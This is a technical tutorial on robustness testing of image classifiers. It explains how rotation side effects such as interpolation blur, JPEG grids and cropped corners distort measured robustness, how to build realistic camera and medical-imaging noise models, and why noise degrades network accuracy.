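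The choice of filling alone can affect accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues compared black filling with mirror filling, which reflects the image across its border. Networks trained with one and tested with the other lost significant accuracy. Networks trained on a random mixture of both roughly matched the better result with each filling.

To test whether lost content explained their results, Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas before rotating it, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these padded images. Accuracy on the most damaging rotation of each image was even lower, at 12% instead of 25% on CIFAR-10 and 24% instead of 45% on ImageNet. Lost content therefore does not explain the failures. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml,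 2019) also reports similar results with and without the larger canvas.

Rotating an image can leave corner pixels missing, which can affect even a network designed to handle rotation. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that estimates an image's orientation and straightens it before classification. Its predictions still changed somewhat with rotation, because the missing pixels could change the orientation estimate.

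Cropping away the empty corners makes objects look bigger once the crop is enlarged to the classifier's input size. The largest upright square that fits inside a square image rotated by 45 degrees has sides only 71% as long as the original's, so objects look 1.41 times bigger. If the crop depends on the angle, the test measures zoom as well as rotation.

### How interpolation changes the measured robustness

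Bilinear interpolation blurs fine detail. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels turns uniform grey wherever the new pixels fall midway between four old ones. Nearest-neighbour interpolation avoids this averaging but makes straight edges jagged. *Harmformer* (2024) notes that when a network trains only on upright images, the training images are sharp but the rotated test images contain interpolation errors.

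Gandikota and colleagues measured how much the choice of method matters by rotating CIFAR-10 images through a full circle in 1-degree steps with each method. They reported average accuracy over all angles and a stricter score that counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every angle.

| Network | Score | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Average | 35.1% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
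| Trained on rotated copies | Average | 80.5% | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| Trained on the most damaging of 10 rotations | Every angle correct | 37.0% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| Straightens each image first | Every angle correct | 34.6% | 68.6% | 74.5% |

The last network uses the directions in which brightness changes to rotate each image to a standard orientation. Its strict score more than doubles from nearest-neighbour to bicubic interpolation, with the same weights and angles. The network in the second row was trained with nearest-neighbour rotations and scored highest on them. The third was trained with bilinear rotations and did much worse on nearest-neighbour ones.

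Higher resolution reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022), strict scores on 224-by-224 photographs of birds still differed by more than 15 points between interpolation methods. Interpolation also affects networks designed for rotation. In theory, these networks shouldn't need rotated training images, but *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) found that they still benefited from them, partly because training on them compensates for interpolation errors.

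The test itself partly causes these errors. Gandikota and colleagues point out that rotating a photograph in software resamples an image the camera has already sampled, while a photograph of a tilted object is sampled only once. A frozen classifier may therefore do better on photographs from a tilted camera than a rotation test suggests.

### The JPEG grid can give away the angle

JPEG compression divides a photograph into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid in the image. When software rotates the photograph, the grid turns with it, whereas in a photograph taken with a tilted camera the grid lines up with the frame.

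Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, found that networks can use this grid to measure the angle. These networks estimate how far a photograph has been rotated instead of classifying what it shows. Woehrer made the training and test images by rotating upright photographs and cropping away the empty corners. One network had an average error of 2.84 degrees, which rose to 24.45 degrees when Woehrer saved each rotated test image once more as a high-quality JPEG.

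Two further tests confirmed the cause:

- Woehrer rotated random noise textures, which have no correct way up. The grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so it can reveal the angle only up to a multiple of 90 degrees. By chance, 11% of guesses would be within 5 degrees of such an answer. The network managed 13% when the textures had no grid, 42% after light JPEG compression and 96% after heavy compression.
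- Woehrer blurred the original grid out of test photographs and stamped on a new one, turned 20 degrees away from the content. Two networks followed the new grid on 97% of the images, yet still chose the correct quarter of the circle about 90% of the time. They used the content for the rough orientation and the grid for the exact angle.

The problem was large only for networks that had trained on at least 83,000 photographs and chose between 1-degree categories. Networks that gave the angle as a continuous value changed by no more than about 1.2 degrees. Re-saving every training image after rotation, with varying quality and interpolation methods, largely solved the problem. When the conflict test was repeated after this change, at most 6% of nearly every network's predictions followed the misleading grid.

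This result shows that rotation software leaves traces strong enough for a network to rely on. If a developer uses the same software for augmentation and testing, a classifier could depend on these traces in both, and the test would not reveal it. The result is not evidence that object classifiers fail because of JPEG grids.

### Controls for a rotation or shear test

A tester can separate most of these side effects from the rotation itself without changing the classifier:

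- **Quarter turns.** Turning a square image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees creates no blur and no empty corners. Errors that appear here come from the new orientation, provided the label is still valid.
- **Padding first.** *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022) adds rows and columns of zeros around each image so that no content leaves the frame. A square needs a canvas about 41% wider to fit at every angle. If the classifier then shrinks the canvas to its usual input size, the object becomes smaller, so the unrotated images need the same padding.
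- **A common disc.** *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, during both training and testing. The visible area is then the same at every angle. With a frozen classifier, the tester can apply the disc only to test images. It hides 21% of a square, so the tester should first measure how much accuracy it costs at zero degrees.
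- **Several interpolation methods.** If the tolerance limit is 20 degrees with one method and 10 with another, the test has not measured rotation alone.
- **Turning there and back.** Rotating an image by 20 degrees and then by −20 degrees leaves it upright but blurs it twice. With the common disc in place, any loss of accuracy comes from resampling.
- **Saving again.** If the real camera stores JPEG files, the tester can save each rotated image as a JPEG so that it has a grid aligned with the frame.

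The most direct check is to tilt the camera or the object and take new photographs. Even a small set can show whether the artificial rotations are misleading.

### Random rotations and the worst rotation for each image

Engstrom and colleagues tested ordinary networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of the image size. In one test, they chose the rotation and shift at random. In another, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image, and counted the image as misclassified if any combination caused an error.

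| Images | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 | Random rotation only | Worst rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 94% | 26% | 96% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 61% | 3% | 75% | 25% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 31% | 68% | 45% |

The worst combination differs by image, so this score is much stricter than the lowest point on an accuracy curve. It also depends on how many combinations the tester tries. When each image was scored on the worst of 10 random combinations, accuracy was 73% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet.

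The random result is the better guide when a camera takes one photograph of each object at an unpredictable angle. If a drone films an object from hundreds of angles and a single error triggers an alarm, the worst-case result is more useful.

The angles that caused errors were often scattered. A network could misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and then fail again. A tolerance limit therefore describes average performance over a set of images and does not guarantee that the network will classify each image correctly at every smaller angle.

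In *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, Maheshwari (2022) measured the accuracy of downloaded networks on ordinary photographs at different rotation angles. The tests used all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, so the margin of sampling error is only about 0.4 points at each angle. The networks included ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

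| Rotation (degrees) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 75.9% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The accuracy of both networks declined gradually. Shifts did less damage, as the design of convolution would suggest. Moving the image sideways by 10% of its width lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.7 points. Flipping it upside down lowered accuracy to 51.6%. Because a flip requires no interpolation and leaves no empty corners, orientation alone can account for this loss of about 25 points.

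Rotation is much less harmful when the subject has no natural upright position. Gandikota and colleagues tested a skin lesion classifier trained without rotated copies of its images. Its accuracy was 93.8% on unrotated images and averaged 91.7% across all rotation angles. But it was correct at every angle for only 82.5% of the images, so a doctor who photographed the same lesion twice at different angles could get two different answers.

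### Why accuracy can recover at larger angles

A hexagonal nut looks the same after every 60-degree turn. If a classifier was trained on only one orientation, its accuracy on the nut should be lowest at about 30 degrees, recover at 60 and then decline again. Accuracy on a square part should recover every 90 degrees, and rotation should not affect accuracy on a plain round washer. If a test contains several such classes, their combined accuracy curve will be uneven. Plotting each class separately makes the cause easier to see.

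Heruth tested a small convolutional network on nuts, washers, cube faces and electrical connectors. The network was trained on only three photographs per class, with no rotated copies.

| Rotation (degrees) | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 210 | 240 | 270 | 300 | 330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90 | 90 | 76 | 65 | 50 | 46 | 19 | 28 | 37 | 71 | 74 | 76 |

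The recovery after 180 degrees is too large to be chance, but most of it comes from the parts returning to their original orientation. The finer details are unreliable because the test used only 68 images and one training run. The margin of error is about 12 points near 50% accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues found false thresholds in their early point-cloud results for the same reason.

The network classified 61 of the 68 images correctly at zero degrees, but only 13 at 180 degrees. Symmetry makes this drop more surprising, because ideal nuts, washers and cube faces look the same after a half turn, and they make up 51 of the images. Even if the network got all 17 connectors wrong after the turn, it should still have classified at least 44 images correctly, or 65%. It may have relied on something that did turn, such as shadows or the angle of the camera.

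Heruth also built a classifier that discards orientation. It samples the image in circles around the centre, so that rotation becomes a shift along each circle, and then keeps only the strength of each repeating pattern. Its accuracy stayed between 69% and 75% at all 12 angles, but on upright parts it was less accurate than the ordinary network, at 72% compared with 90%. When both networks trained on more images, including rotated copies, they scored 100% at every angle, although that test had only 18 images.

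Searching for the best orientation at test time is another option, but it can worsen predictions on upright images, as *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) found with handwritten digits.

### Rotation compared with other spatial changes

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, a broader task than classification. It applied 42 kinds of alteration at three severities each, plus seven with no severity setting, such as flipping the image. Mild spatial changes often lowered scores more than severe changes to colour or compression. On the more visual of two question sets, the mildest glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points across nine models. The heaviest JPEG compression lowered scores by less than 1 point in two of the main model families.

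Enlarging the image by interpolation caused the largest losses, of up to 34 points. Strong elastic distortion, which bends the image unevenly, led to a loss of about 25 points. Flipping the image upside down led to a loss of 10.3 points, although the flip may have changed the correct answer to some questions.

Ordinary rotation and shear did much less damage. Saxena and colleagues tested rotations of 5, 15 and 30 degrees and shears of 5, 15 and 25 degrees. On the same question set, neither was among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models at any severity. On the other set, which relies more on reasoning, rotation was among the top five for four models but lowered their scores by only 1.5 to 3.4 points. The models were mainly vulnerable to resampling and local distortion, so a rotation test with poor interpolation could make them look much more sensitive to angle than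 they are.

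## Choosing a noise model that matches the detector

Many robustness tests add a random number to each pixel of the finished image, drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. Few detectors produce noise like this. In a camera, bright pixels are noisier than dark ones, part of the noise repeats in every frame, and the camera's software alters the rest before saving the file. A tolerance limit measured with the wrong noise can be too high or too low, depending on whether the classifier relies on bright areas or on faint detail in dark ones.

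### From light to the stored image

Noise enters a digital image at several points, in roughly this order:

1. Light arrives as separate photons, some of which free electrons that the pixel collects. The arrivals are random, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average might collect 92 in one exposure and 109 in the next. This is shot noise. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is √100 = 10 electrons.
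2. Heat frees electrons even in darkness. This dark current grows with temperature and exposure time, and it has shot noise of its own. It can also be uneven. *Characterization of the commercial spectrograph system for astronomical observations* (2026) describes a warm sensor with a parallelogram-shaped pattern about 180 pixels wide, which faded rapidly at lower temperatures.
3. The electronics convert the charge to a voltage and amplify it, which adds read noise. Its size does not depend on the brightness of the pixel. Many sensors read one row at a time, so a disturbance can shift a whole row up or down. This row noise looks like faint horizontal stripes.
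4. No two pixels are identical. Some always read slightly high, and some respond more strongly to light. These differences are fixed-pattern noise, which stays the same from frame to frame.
5. A converter rounds the voltage to a whole number. The rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.29 steps. The converter also clips values outside its range, which hides noise in saturated areas. If it clips at zero, it cuts off the negative half of the read noise in black areas and makes them slightly too bright.

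Shot noise usually dominates in well-lit images and read noise in dim ones. Dark current matters mainly in long exposures. *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025) treats it as negligible in laboratory tests that used a bright lamp and short exposures. Fixed-pattern noise varies by sensor. *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC* (Bhatt and Kaiser, 2025) found that it was not a relevant source of noise in the phones and cameras tested.

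Each image needs a new random draw of shot, read and row noise, but all images from one simulated camera should share the same fixed pattern.

### The Poisson-Gaussian model

The most common physical model keeps only shot noise and read noise. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, its recorded brightness is

y = K × Poisson(N) + Gaussian(0, b)

where K is the gain, the number of brightness units per electron, and b is the variance of the read noise. The average brightness is μ = KN, and the variance is

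variance = Kμ + b

The variance therefore increases linearly with brightness. When the signal is measured in electrons, K is 1 and the variance is N plus the square of the read noise.

Suppose the read noise is 5 electrons. A pixel that collects 100 electrons has a total noise of √(100 + 25) = 11.2 electrons and a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.9. A tester who knows the noise only at that pixel might add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 11.2 electrons to every pixel.

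| Signal (electrons) | Actual noise | Actual signal-to-noise ratio | Ratio with uniform noise of 11.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 32.0 | 31 | 89 |
| 10,000 | 100.1 | 100 | 894 |

The uniform noise is almost twice the correct strength in the dim pixel and about a ninth of the correct strength in the brightest one. As a result, a classifier that uses faint features would look more fragile than it is, and one that uses fine texture in bright areas would look more robust than it is.

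Read noise is not always Gaussian. For very dark photographs, *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) replaces the Gaussian with a Tukey lambda distribution, and *LiteKD-Net* (2026) uses the same approach. To generate it, software draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and calculates

read noise = s × (u^λ − (1 − u)^λ) / λ

where s sets the size and λ the shape. A λ of about 0.14 gives nearly Gaussian noise, and lower values make extreme readings more common. As λ approaches zero, about 230 pixels in a million lie more than five standard deviations from the average, compared with fewer than one for a Gaussian. In an image of stars or diffraction spots, those isolated bright pixels could look like real features.

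Sometimes no simple formula fits a detector's noise. In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate the position of a small engraved figure from extremely faint images. With an exposure of 10 microseconds, the signal in each bright pixel was about 2 brightness units. They calculated that shot noise would also be about 2 units, but the camera's noise in darkness was about 15, so its variance was more than 50 times larger. The dark noise did not change with exposure time below 10 milliseconds, which suggests it was read noise rather than dark current.

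Weimar and colleagues could not easily find an accurate model for a histogram of 50,000 readings from one pixel, which was roughly Gaussian in outline but differed significantly from a Gaussian. For such a camera, a tester could record frames in darkness and add them to clean images to reproduce the read noise without a formula.

### Using light levels as severities

A tester who knows how many electrons a pixel collects can express noise severity as a light level or an exposure time instead of an arbitrary number. In *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses*, Goesele, Andersen and colleagues (2025) calculated how many photons reach each pixel of a very small camera. The count is proportional to the light on the scene, the exposure time, the area of the lens opening and the square of the angle that one pixel covers.

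Even a perfect camera has shot noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio cannot exceed the square root of the photon count. By a photographic rule of thumb, an acceptable image needs a ratio of 10, which requires at least 100 photons per pixel, and an excellent one needs a ratio of 40, which requires at least 1,600. These standards are for human viewers, and a classifier may need more light or less.

Smart glasses have little light to work with because the wearer's head moves, and long exposures blur the image. For one camera design, Goesele and colleagues found that an exposure of 2.6 milliseconds would keep half the frames free of motion blur. Their formula then gives the following best-case figures for a green pixel that views a medium-grey surface, with 1-micrometre pixels and an f/1.8 lens:

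| Scene | Light (lux) | Photons per pixel | Highest possible signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family room | 50 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Bright office | 500 | 66 | 8.1 |
| Sunny outdoors | 50,000 | 6,600 | 81 |

A blue pixel receives 38% as many photons as a green one under the same lamp, so realistic noise also differs between colours. A tester who adds equal noise to all three colour channels misses this difference.

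Goesele and colleagues also needed images from cameras smaller than any they could buy, so they took photographs with larger cameras and added the blur and noise they expected from the small ones. A tester can do the same to judge a frozen classifier before its camera exists, though the result depends on the predicted noise being right.

### Allowing for noise already in the image

Test photographs contain noise of their own. Multiplying a photograph by 0.5 to imitate a darker scene also halves its existing noise, and the tester has to add only the missing part. Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, worked out how much that is. If the light falls to a fraction p of its original level and the gain stays the same, the variance to add is

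p(1 − p)Kμ + (1 − p²)b

where μ is the original brightness. Take the pixel of 100 electrons with read noise of 5 electrons, and halve the light. The new pixel should have a variance of 50 + 25 = 75. The scaled photograph already has 0.25 × 125 = 31.25, so the tester adds 43.75. Adding the full 75 would make the noise 19% too strong.

If the light falls to a tenth, ignoring the existing noise makes the result only 2% too noisy. Yoshimura and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared darkened images with real ones. This method cannot imitate a brighter scene, because when p is greater than 1 the formula gives a negative variance to add, and the tester would have to remove noise.

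### Why noise must come before processing

The noise models above describe raw sensor data. Cameras usually process this data heavily before saving a picture, and each step changes the noise.

Most colour sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and demosaicing fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. In the simplest version, a missing green value is the average of four measured ones, so its noise is half as strong as theirs and has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each. Noise that is independent at each pixel in the raw data therefore becomes soft coloured blotches that cover several pixels.

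Scientists often take the logarithm of an image to make faint features visible, and this brightness scaling changes the size of the noise. For small amounts of noise, the standard deviation after a natural logarithm is about 1 divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. With read noise of 5 electrons, that is 0.11 for a pixel of 100 electrons and 0.01 for one of 10,000. The brighter pixel has more noise in the raw data but much less in the logarithmic image. Adding noise of the same size to every pixel after the logarithm would not reproduce this difference.

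Denoising removes much of the fine grain and some real detail, and compression discards more of both. In *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) estimated the noise in finished photographs from a camera on a small self-driving vehicle. The noise had a standard deviation of less than half a brightness step, so they left it out of their standard simulation. When they added noise to see its effect, they used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 steps, at least five times what they had measured.

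Shrinking an image weakens its noise, as rotating it does. If the classifier's preprocessing averages each 4 by 4 block of pixels, independent noise added afterward at its original strength would be four times too strong.

Blurring a photograph in software smooths its read noise. When a real camera shakes, the blur happens before the electronics add that noise, so a software-blurred image has too little of it. Yoshimura and colleagues added the missing noise back after blurring.

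Their experiments suggest that results on real photographs can depend on whether training images are altered before or after processing. They trained networks to find people in images with altered brightness, contrast, colour and blur, then tested them on real pictures of very dark or high-contrast scenes. With simple image processing, the detection score was 20.4 out of 100 when the alterations came after processing and 43.3 when they came before. Matching the noise to the sensor raised the score to 45.3. The first comparison exaggerates the benefit of altering images before processing, because they had tuned the "after" alterations for a more elaborate processing program, and those alterations scored 46.8 with that program. The gain from matching the noise is smaller but easier to interpret.

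Testers who have only finished photographs can partly reverse the processing, add noise to the approximate raw values and process the image again. This cannot restore clipped highlights or detail that compression discarded, but it puts more realistic amounts of noise in the dark and bright areas.

### Noise in MRI, ultrasound, radar and tunnelling microscopy

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures two numbers for each point, both with Gaussian noise. Most medical images show only their combined magnitude:

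M = √((A + n₁)² + n₂²)

where A is the true signal and n₁ and n₂ are the two noise values, each with standard deviation σ. The result has Rician noise. Where there is no signal, the average is 1.25σ instead of zero, so noise turns black areas grey. When the signal is more than about 3σ, the noise is close to Gaussian. A tester can generate Rician noise by applying the formula directly. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to the finished image would leave the average of the background unchanged and produce negative values that no magnitude image contains.

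Ultrasound and radar images contain speckle, a grainy pattern that forms when waves reflected from many small objects interfere. Speckle multiplies the signal instead of adding to it. In the standard model, the intensity at each point is the true intensity times a random number from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 1 at every brightness, so a stronger transmitter does not improve it. Averaging L independent images raises the ratio to √L. The grains are about as large as the finest detail the instrument can resolve, which may be several pixels wide, so giving each pixel its own random number makes the simulated speckle too fine.

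A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface line by line, and its typical defects follow from that movement. Tanksale and Stauber (2026), in *Prediction of the Hubbard U parameter from scanning tunneling microscopy images*, studied networks that estimate how strongly electrons repel each other in twisted layers of graphene. They made three altered versions of their simulated images:

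- The mild set had weak Gaussian noise, small changes in overall intensity, blur in one direction to imitate an imperfect tip, and streaks along the scan lines.
- The distorted set had small stretches and shears that changed lengths by up to about 1.7%, to imitate strain in the sample or an error in the microscope's scale.
- The noisy set combined stronger versions of the noise, streaks, blur and intensity changes.

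The alterations were kept mild enough that the main peaks stayed visible and the original label remained meaningful. However, they were applied after a Fourier transform, which turns a picture into a map of its repeating patterns. A real microscope produces streaks before that step. Offsets between horizontal scan lines would become one vertical line through the centre of the transformed image, not streaks across it. The alterations test whether a network tolerates imperfect images, but they do not accurately reproduce the effects of microscope noise.

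### Noise-model fitting step by step

To use the Poisson-Gaussian model for a particular camera, a tester needs its gain and read noise. Data sheets are a starting point, but *Probing microsecond dynamics of disperse nanoparticles at oil-water interfaces* (2025) warns that they may give optimal or average values. The tester can measure both numbers without special equipment:

1. Set the camera to the gain and temperature it will have in use. Turn off noise reduction and save uncompressed raw files.
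2. Photograph a static, evenly lit surface at many exposure times, from nearly dark to nearly saturated. Take at least two frames at each. Bhatt and Kaiser photographed a large poster board in the shade on sunny days, with the lens out of focus to hide its texture.
3. Subtract the two frames of each pair. Fixed-pattern noise and uneven lighting cancel, while the random noise remains. The difference has twice the variance of a single frame, so divide it by two.
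4. Plot the variance against the average brightness and fit a straight line, leaving out clipped values. The slope is the gain K, and the height at zero brightness is the read-noise variance b.
5. Cover the lens and take dark frames at the exposure time that the camera will have in use. These give a direct measurement of read noise, row noise and dark current.
6. Repeat the measurements at every gain setting that matters.

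Suppose the variance is 31.25 at an average brightness of 50 units and 256.25 at 500 units. The slope is 225/450 = 0.5 units per electron, and the line meets the variance axis at 6.25. The read noise is therefore √6.25 = 2.5 units, or 5 electrons, as in the earlier example.

The method can be very accurate. *A search for photometric variability towards the globular cluster M3* (2025) used it on an astronomical camera and measured 0.414 electrons per brightness unit, compared with the manufacturer's figure of 0.412.

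Yoshimura and colleagues used bursts of 100 frames instead of pairs. They photographed a chart with 24 coloured patches and calculated each pixel's average and variance over time. Because each pixel is compared only with itself, darkening towards the edge of the lens does not affect the result. At each of three gain settings, a straight-line fit of variance against average explained more than 98% of the differences in variance.

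### Checking the fitted model

A good straight-line fit shows only that the model has the right amount of noise at each brightness. The tester still has to check the noise's distribution and spatial pattern, then compare the model with real frames not used in the fit.

For the distribution, the tester compares histograms of real and simulated noise. Zou and Fu (2022), in *Estimating Fine-Grained Noise Model via Contrastive Learning*, measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

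Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the shares of real and simulated values in each histogram bar. The result is zero when the histograms are identical.

Yoshimura and colleagues instead tested whether the 100 readings from each pixel were consistent with a Gaussian distribution. Most pixels passed, but some dark ones failed, apparently because their readings took only a few distinct values. However, 100 readings can easily miss rare extreme values, so this test is weaker evidence than a histogram of 50,000 readings like the one Weimar and colleagues made.

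Two images can have identical histograms even if one contains random grain and the other contains stripes. To look for stripes, the tester can average each row of a dark frame. With independent read noise of 5 electrons and 1,000 pixels per row, the row averages should have a standard deviation of 5/√1,000, or about 0.16 electrons. If it is 0.5, the sensor has row noise. Correlations between neighbouring pixels in a supposedly raw file suggest that the camera has already processed it.

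The comparison with real frames can reveal problems that the other measurements miss. When Bhatt and Kaiser photographed a plain surface with an iPhone 11 Pro, the noise stopped rising at high sensitivity settings, which is physically impossible. Photographs of textured scenes at the same settings were much noisier, because the phone was smoothing plain areas even in its raw files. The usual measurements therefore underestimated its noise, so Bhatt and Kaiser corrected the model using photographs of textured scenes.

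They then compared the models by running a noise-removal program on real and simulated photographs. For the phone's main camera, the program scored 25.9 decibels on real noise, 31.2 on noise simulated from the manufacturer's figures and 27.8 on noise from the corrected model. The correction closed 64% of the gap, but the simulated noise was still easier to remove than the real noise. They ran this test on the same photographs they had used to correct the model, so new scenes would have been a stricter test. For a professional Sony camera, the correction was unnecessary, and their model agreed closely with Adobe's published figures.

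Weather has no equivalent of the variance line. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) used artificial rain and snow to test programs that count people in crowds. They compared real photographs of bad weather with clear ones and chose measurements that separated the two. These were contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and colour saturation for snow. They then adjusted every severity level until its measurements fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles for real photographs of that weather.

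This check prevents obviously exaggerated weather, but artificial rain could pass it with realistic contrast and saturation and still have streaks of the wrong shape. Hasan and Peng note that the check does not show whether their results would hold in real weather. The check also leaves out the most extreme real conditions, so a tester searching for a tolerance limit could mark the percentile range on the severity axis and keep testing beyond it. The same method works for noise if the tester has real images but no access to the camera.

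### Which noise model to use

The best choice depends on what the tester can measure. From most to least realistic, the main options are:

1. **Real dark frames with simulated shot noise.** This needs access to the camera. The dark frames contain the actual read noise, stripes and fixed pattern, and the tester adds shot noise using the measured gain. Bhatt and Kaiser found that dark frames made their simulated iPhone noise more realistic but gave no measurable improvement for the Sony cameras. They took ten dark frames at each setting. A test with 1,000 images would use each of those about 100 times, so it is better to record more.
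2. **A detailed fitted model.** If storing or reusing dark frames is impractical, the tester can fit separate distributions to the read noise and row noise. This is most useful in dim images, where these sources dominate.
3. **A fitted Poisson-Gaussian model.** Pairs of ordinary exposures are enough. For a good camera in reasonable light, this may be as accurate as the first two options.
4. **Estimated or published noise figures.** Some raw files include the manufacturer's figures, which can be badly wrong for phones. If only old noisy images remain, a network like the one that Zou and Fu trained can estimate the gain, read noise and row noise from them. Many combinations of these values can produce similar images, so the tester should try a range of plausible values.
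5. **Plain Gaussian noise.** This needs no information about the detector. It can compare how sensitive two classifiers are to random changes in pixel values, but its tolerance limit does not correspond to a particular light level or exposure time.

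## How noise across the whole image lowers accuracy

Independent noise can easily obscure the small differences between neighbouring pixels that many classifiers rely on, even though it hardly changes the average brightness of a large area. The noise distorts the outputs of a network's first filters, which in turn changes the averages that later layers use. Eventually, images of different classes can all receive the same label.

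### Why large shapes survive better than fine texture

Suppose every pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness units, and a smooth patch of 20 by 20 pixels is 2 units brighter than its background. In one pixel, the difference is a fifth of the noise. Averaging n independent noise values divides their standard deviation by √n, so the average of all 400 pixels has noise of 10/√400 = 0.5 units, and the 2-unit difference is four times that.

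Suppose the same 400 pixels form a fine checkerboard, alternately 2 units above and below the background. Averaging them cancels the texture along with the noise. A filter that matches the checkerboard adds the differences up instead, but filters in the network's early layers are small. A 3-by-3 filter collects a signal of 9 × 2 = 18 units against noise of 10 × √9 = 30 units, a ratio of 0.6.

The information is still in the image, because a filter that matched all 400 pixels would reach the same ratio of 4 as the smooth patch. But fur, grass and fabric vary too much between photographs to match a fixed template, so a network has to detect them by combining many small, noisy measurements.

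Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, found that noise in bird photographs changed the network's scores most for birds with little contrast and least for birds with distinctive colour patterns. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, brightness noise with a standard deviation of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 87.0% to 43.6%. Noise in colour saturation had little effect.

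### What happens inside the network

Many early filters measure the difference between neighbouring pixels. On a clear sky, such a filter should give almost no response. If each pixel has noise of 10 units, the difference between two pixels has noise of 10√2, or about 14 units, so the filter responds to the empty sky as if it contained faint edges.

The next step in most networks makes this harder to undo, because it sets every negative response to zero. If the responses vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10, their average after this step is about 4. Averaging over a larger area reduces the variation around 4 but does not bring the average back to zero, so later layers receive what looks like a faint texture everywhere.

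Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found evidence that a network's early layers are a weak point. They attached simple classifiers at different depths of a ResNet-50 network and compared their accuracy on clean and altered images. Three popular training methods narrowed the gap in the deep layers but barely changed it in the earliest ones. In a smaller network, the early layers' responses to clean and altered images were most alike near the start of training, then drifted apart. Stopping updates to ResNet-50's early layers partway through training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C, which includes blur and weather as well as noise, from 39.2% to 42.5%. That modest gain suggests that the early layers are only part of the problem.

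Normalisation layers can add to the damage. The most common kind in convolutional networks, batch normalisation, stores the average μ and standard deviation s of each filter's responses to the training images. In use, it converts each response z to

(z − μ) / s

and then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose a filter's training responses had an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. Noise raises these to 5 and 6. The frozen layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 3, so its outputs now have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, where the next layer expects 0 and 1.

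Enough noise may make a network's responses to a cat and a truck more like each other than like its response to any training image. The network can then give nearly every image the same answer, sometimes with high confidence. That answer depends on how the network was trained. *Defect Detection in Magnetic Systems Using U-Net and Statistical Measures* (2026) describes segmentation networks, which mark defects pixel by pixel. At a noise variance of 0.0001, networks trained on clean images scored about 0.05 on an overlap measure where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.85 for networks trained on noisy images. At the highest noise levels, the clean-trained networks often marked almost everything as a defect, while the noise-trained networks marked almost nothing. The clean-trained networks then scored higher, but only because marking everything guarantees some overlap.

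### Adding noise at one spatial frequency at a time

Spatial frequency describes how rapidly brightness changes across an image. A gradual change from light to dark has a low frequency, and stripes one pixel wide have the highest. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, whereas independent pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures the high frequencies first.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no access to the weights. They added a single striped pattern to each image, at a fixed overall strength, and measured the error rate. Repeating this for every frequency and direction gives a map of the classifier's sensitivity. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 test images and patterns that changed a typical pixel by 12.5% of the brightness range. A complete map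 at that image size requires 514 distinct patterns, which means about half a million classifications. For ImageNet, they used the whole validation set with weaker patterns, about 7%, and mapped only the lower frequencies.

Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made them much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. In a related test with noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. This may explain why noise training often makes networks worse on fog and low contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies.

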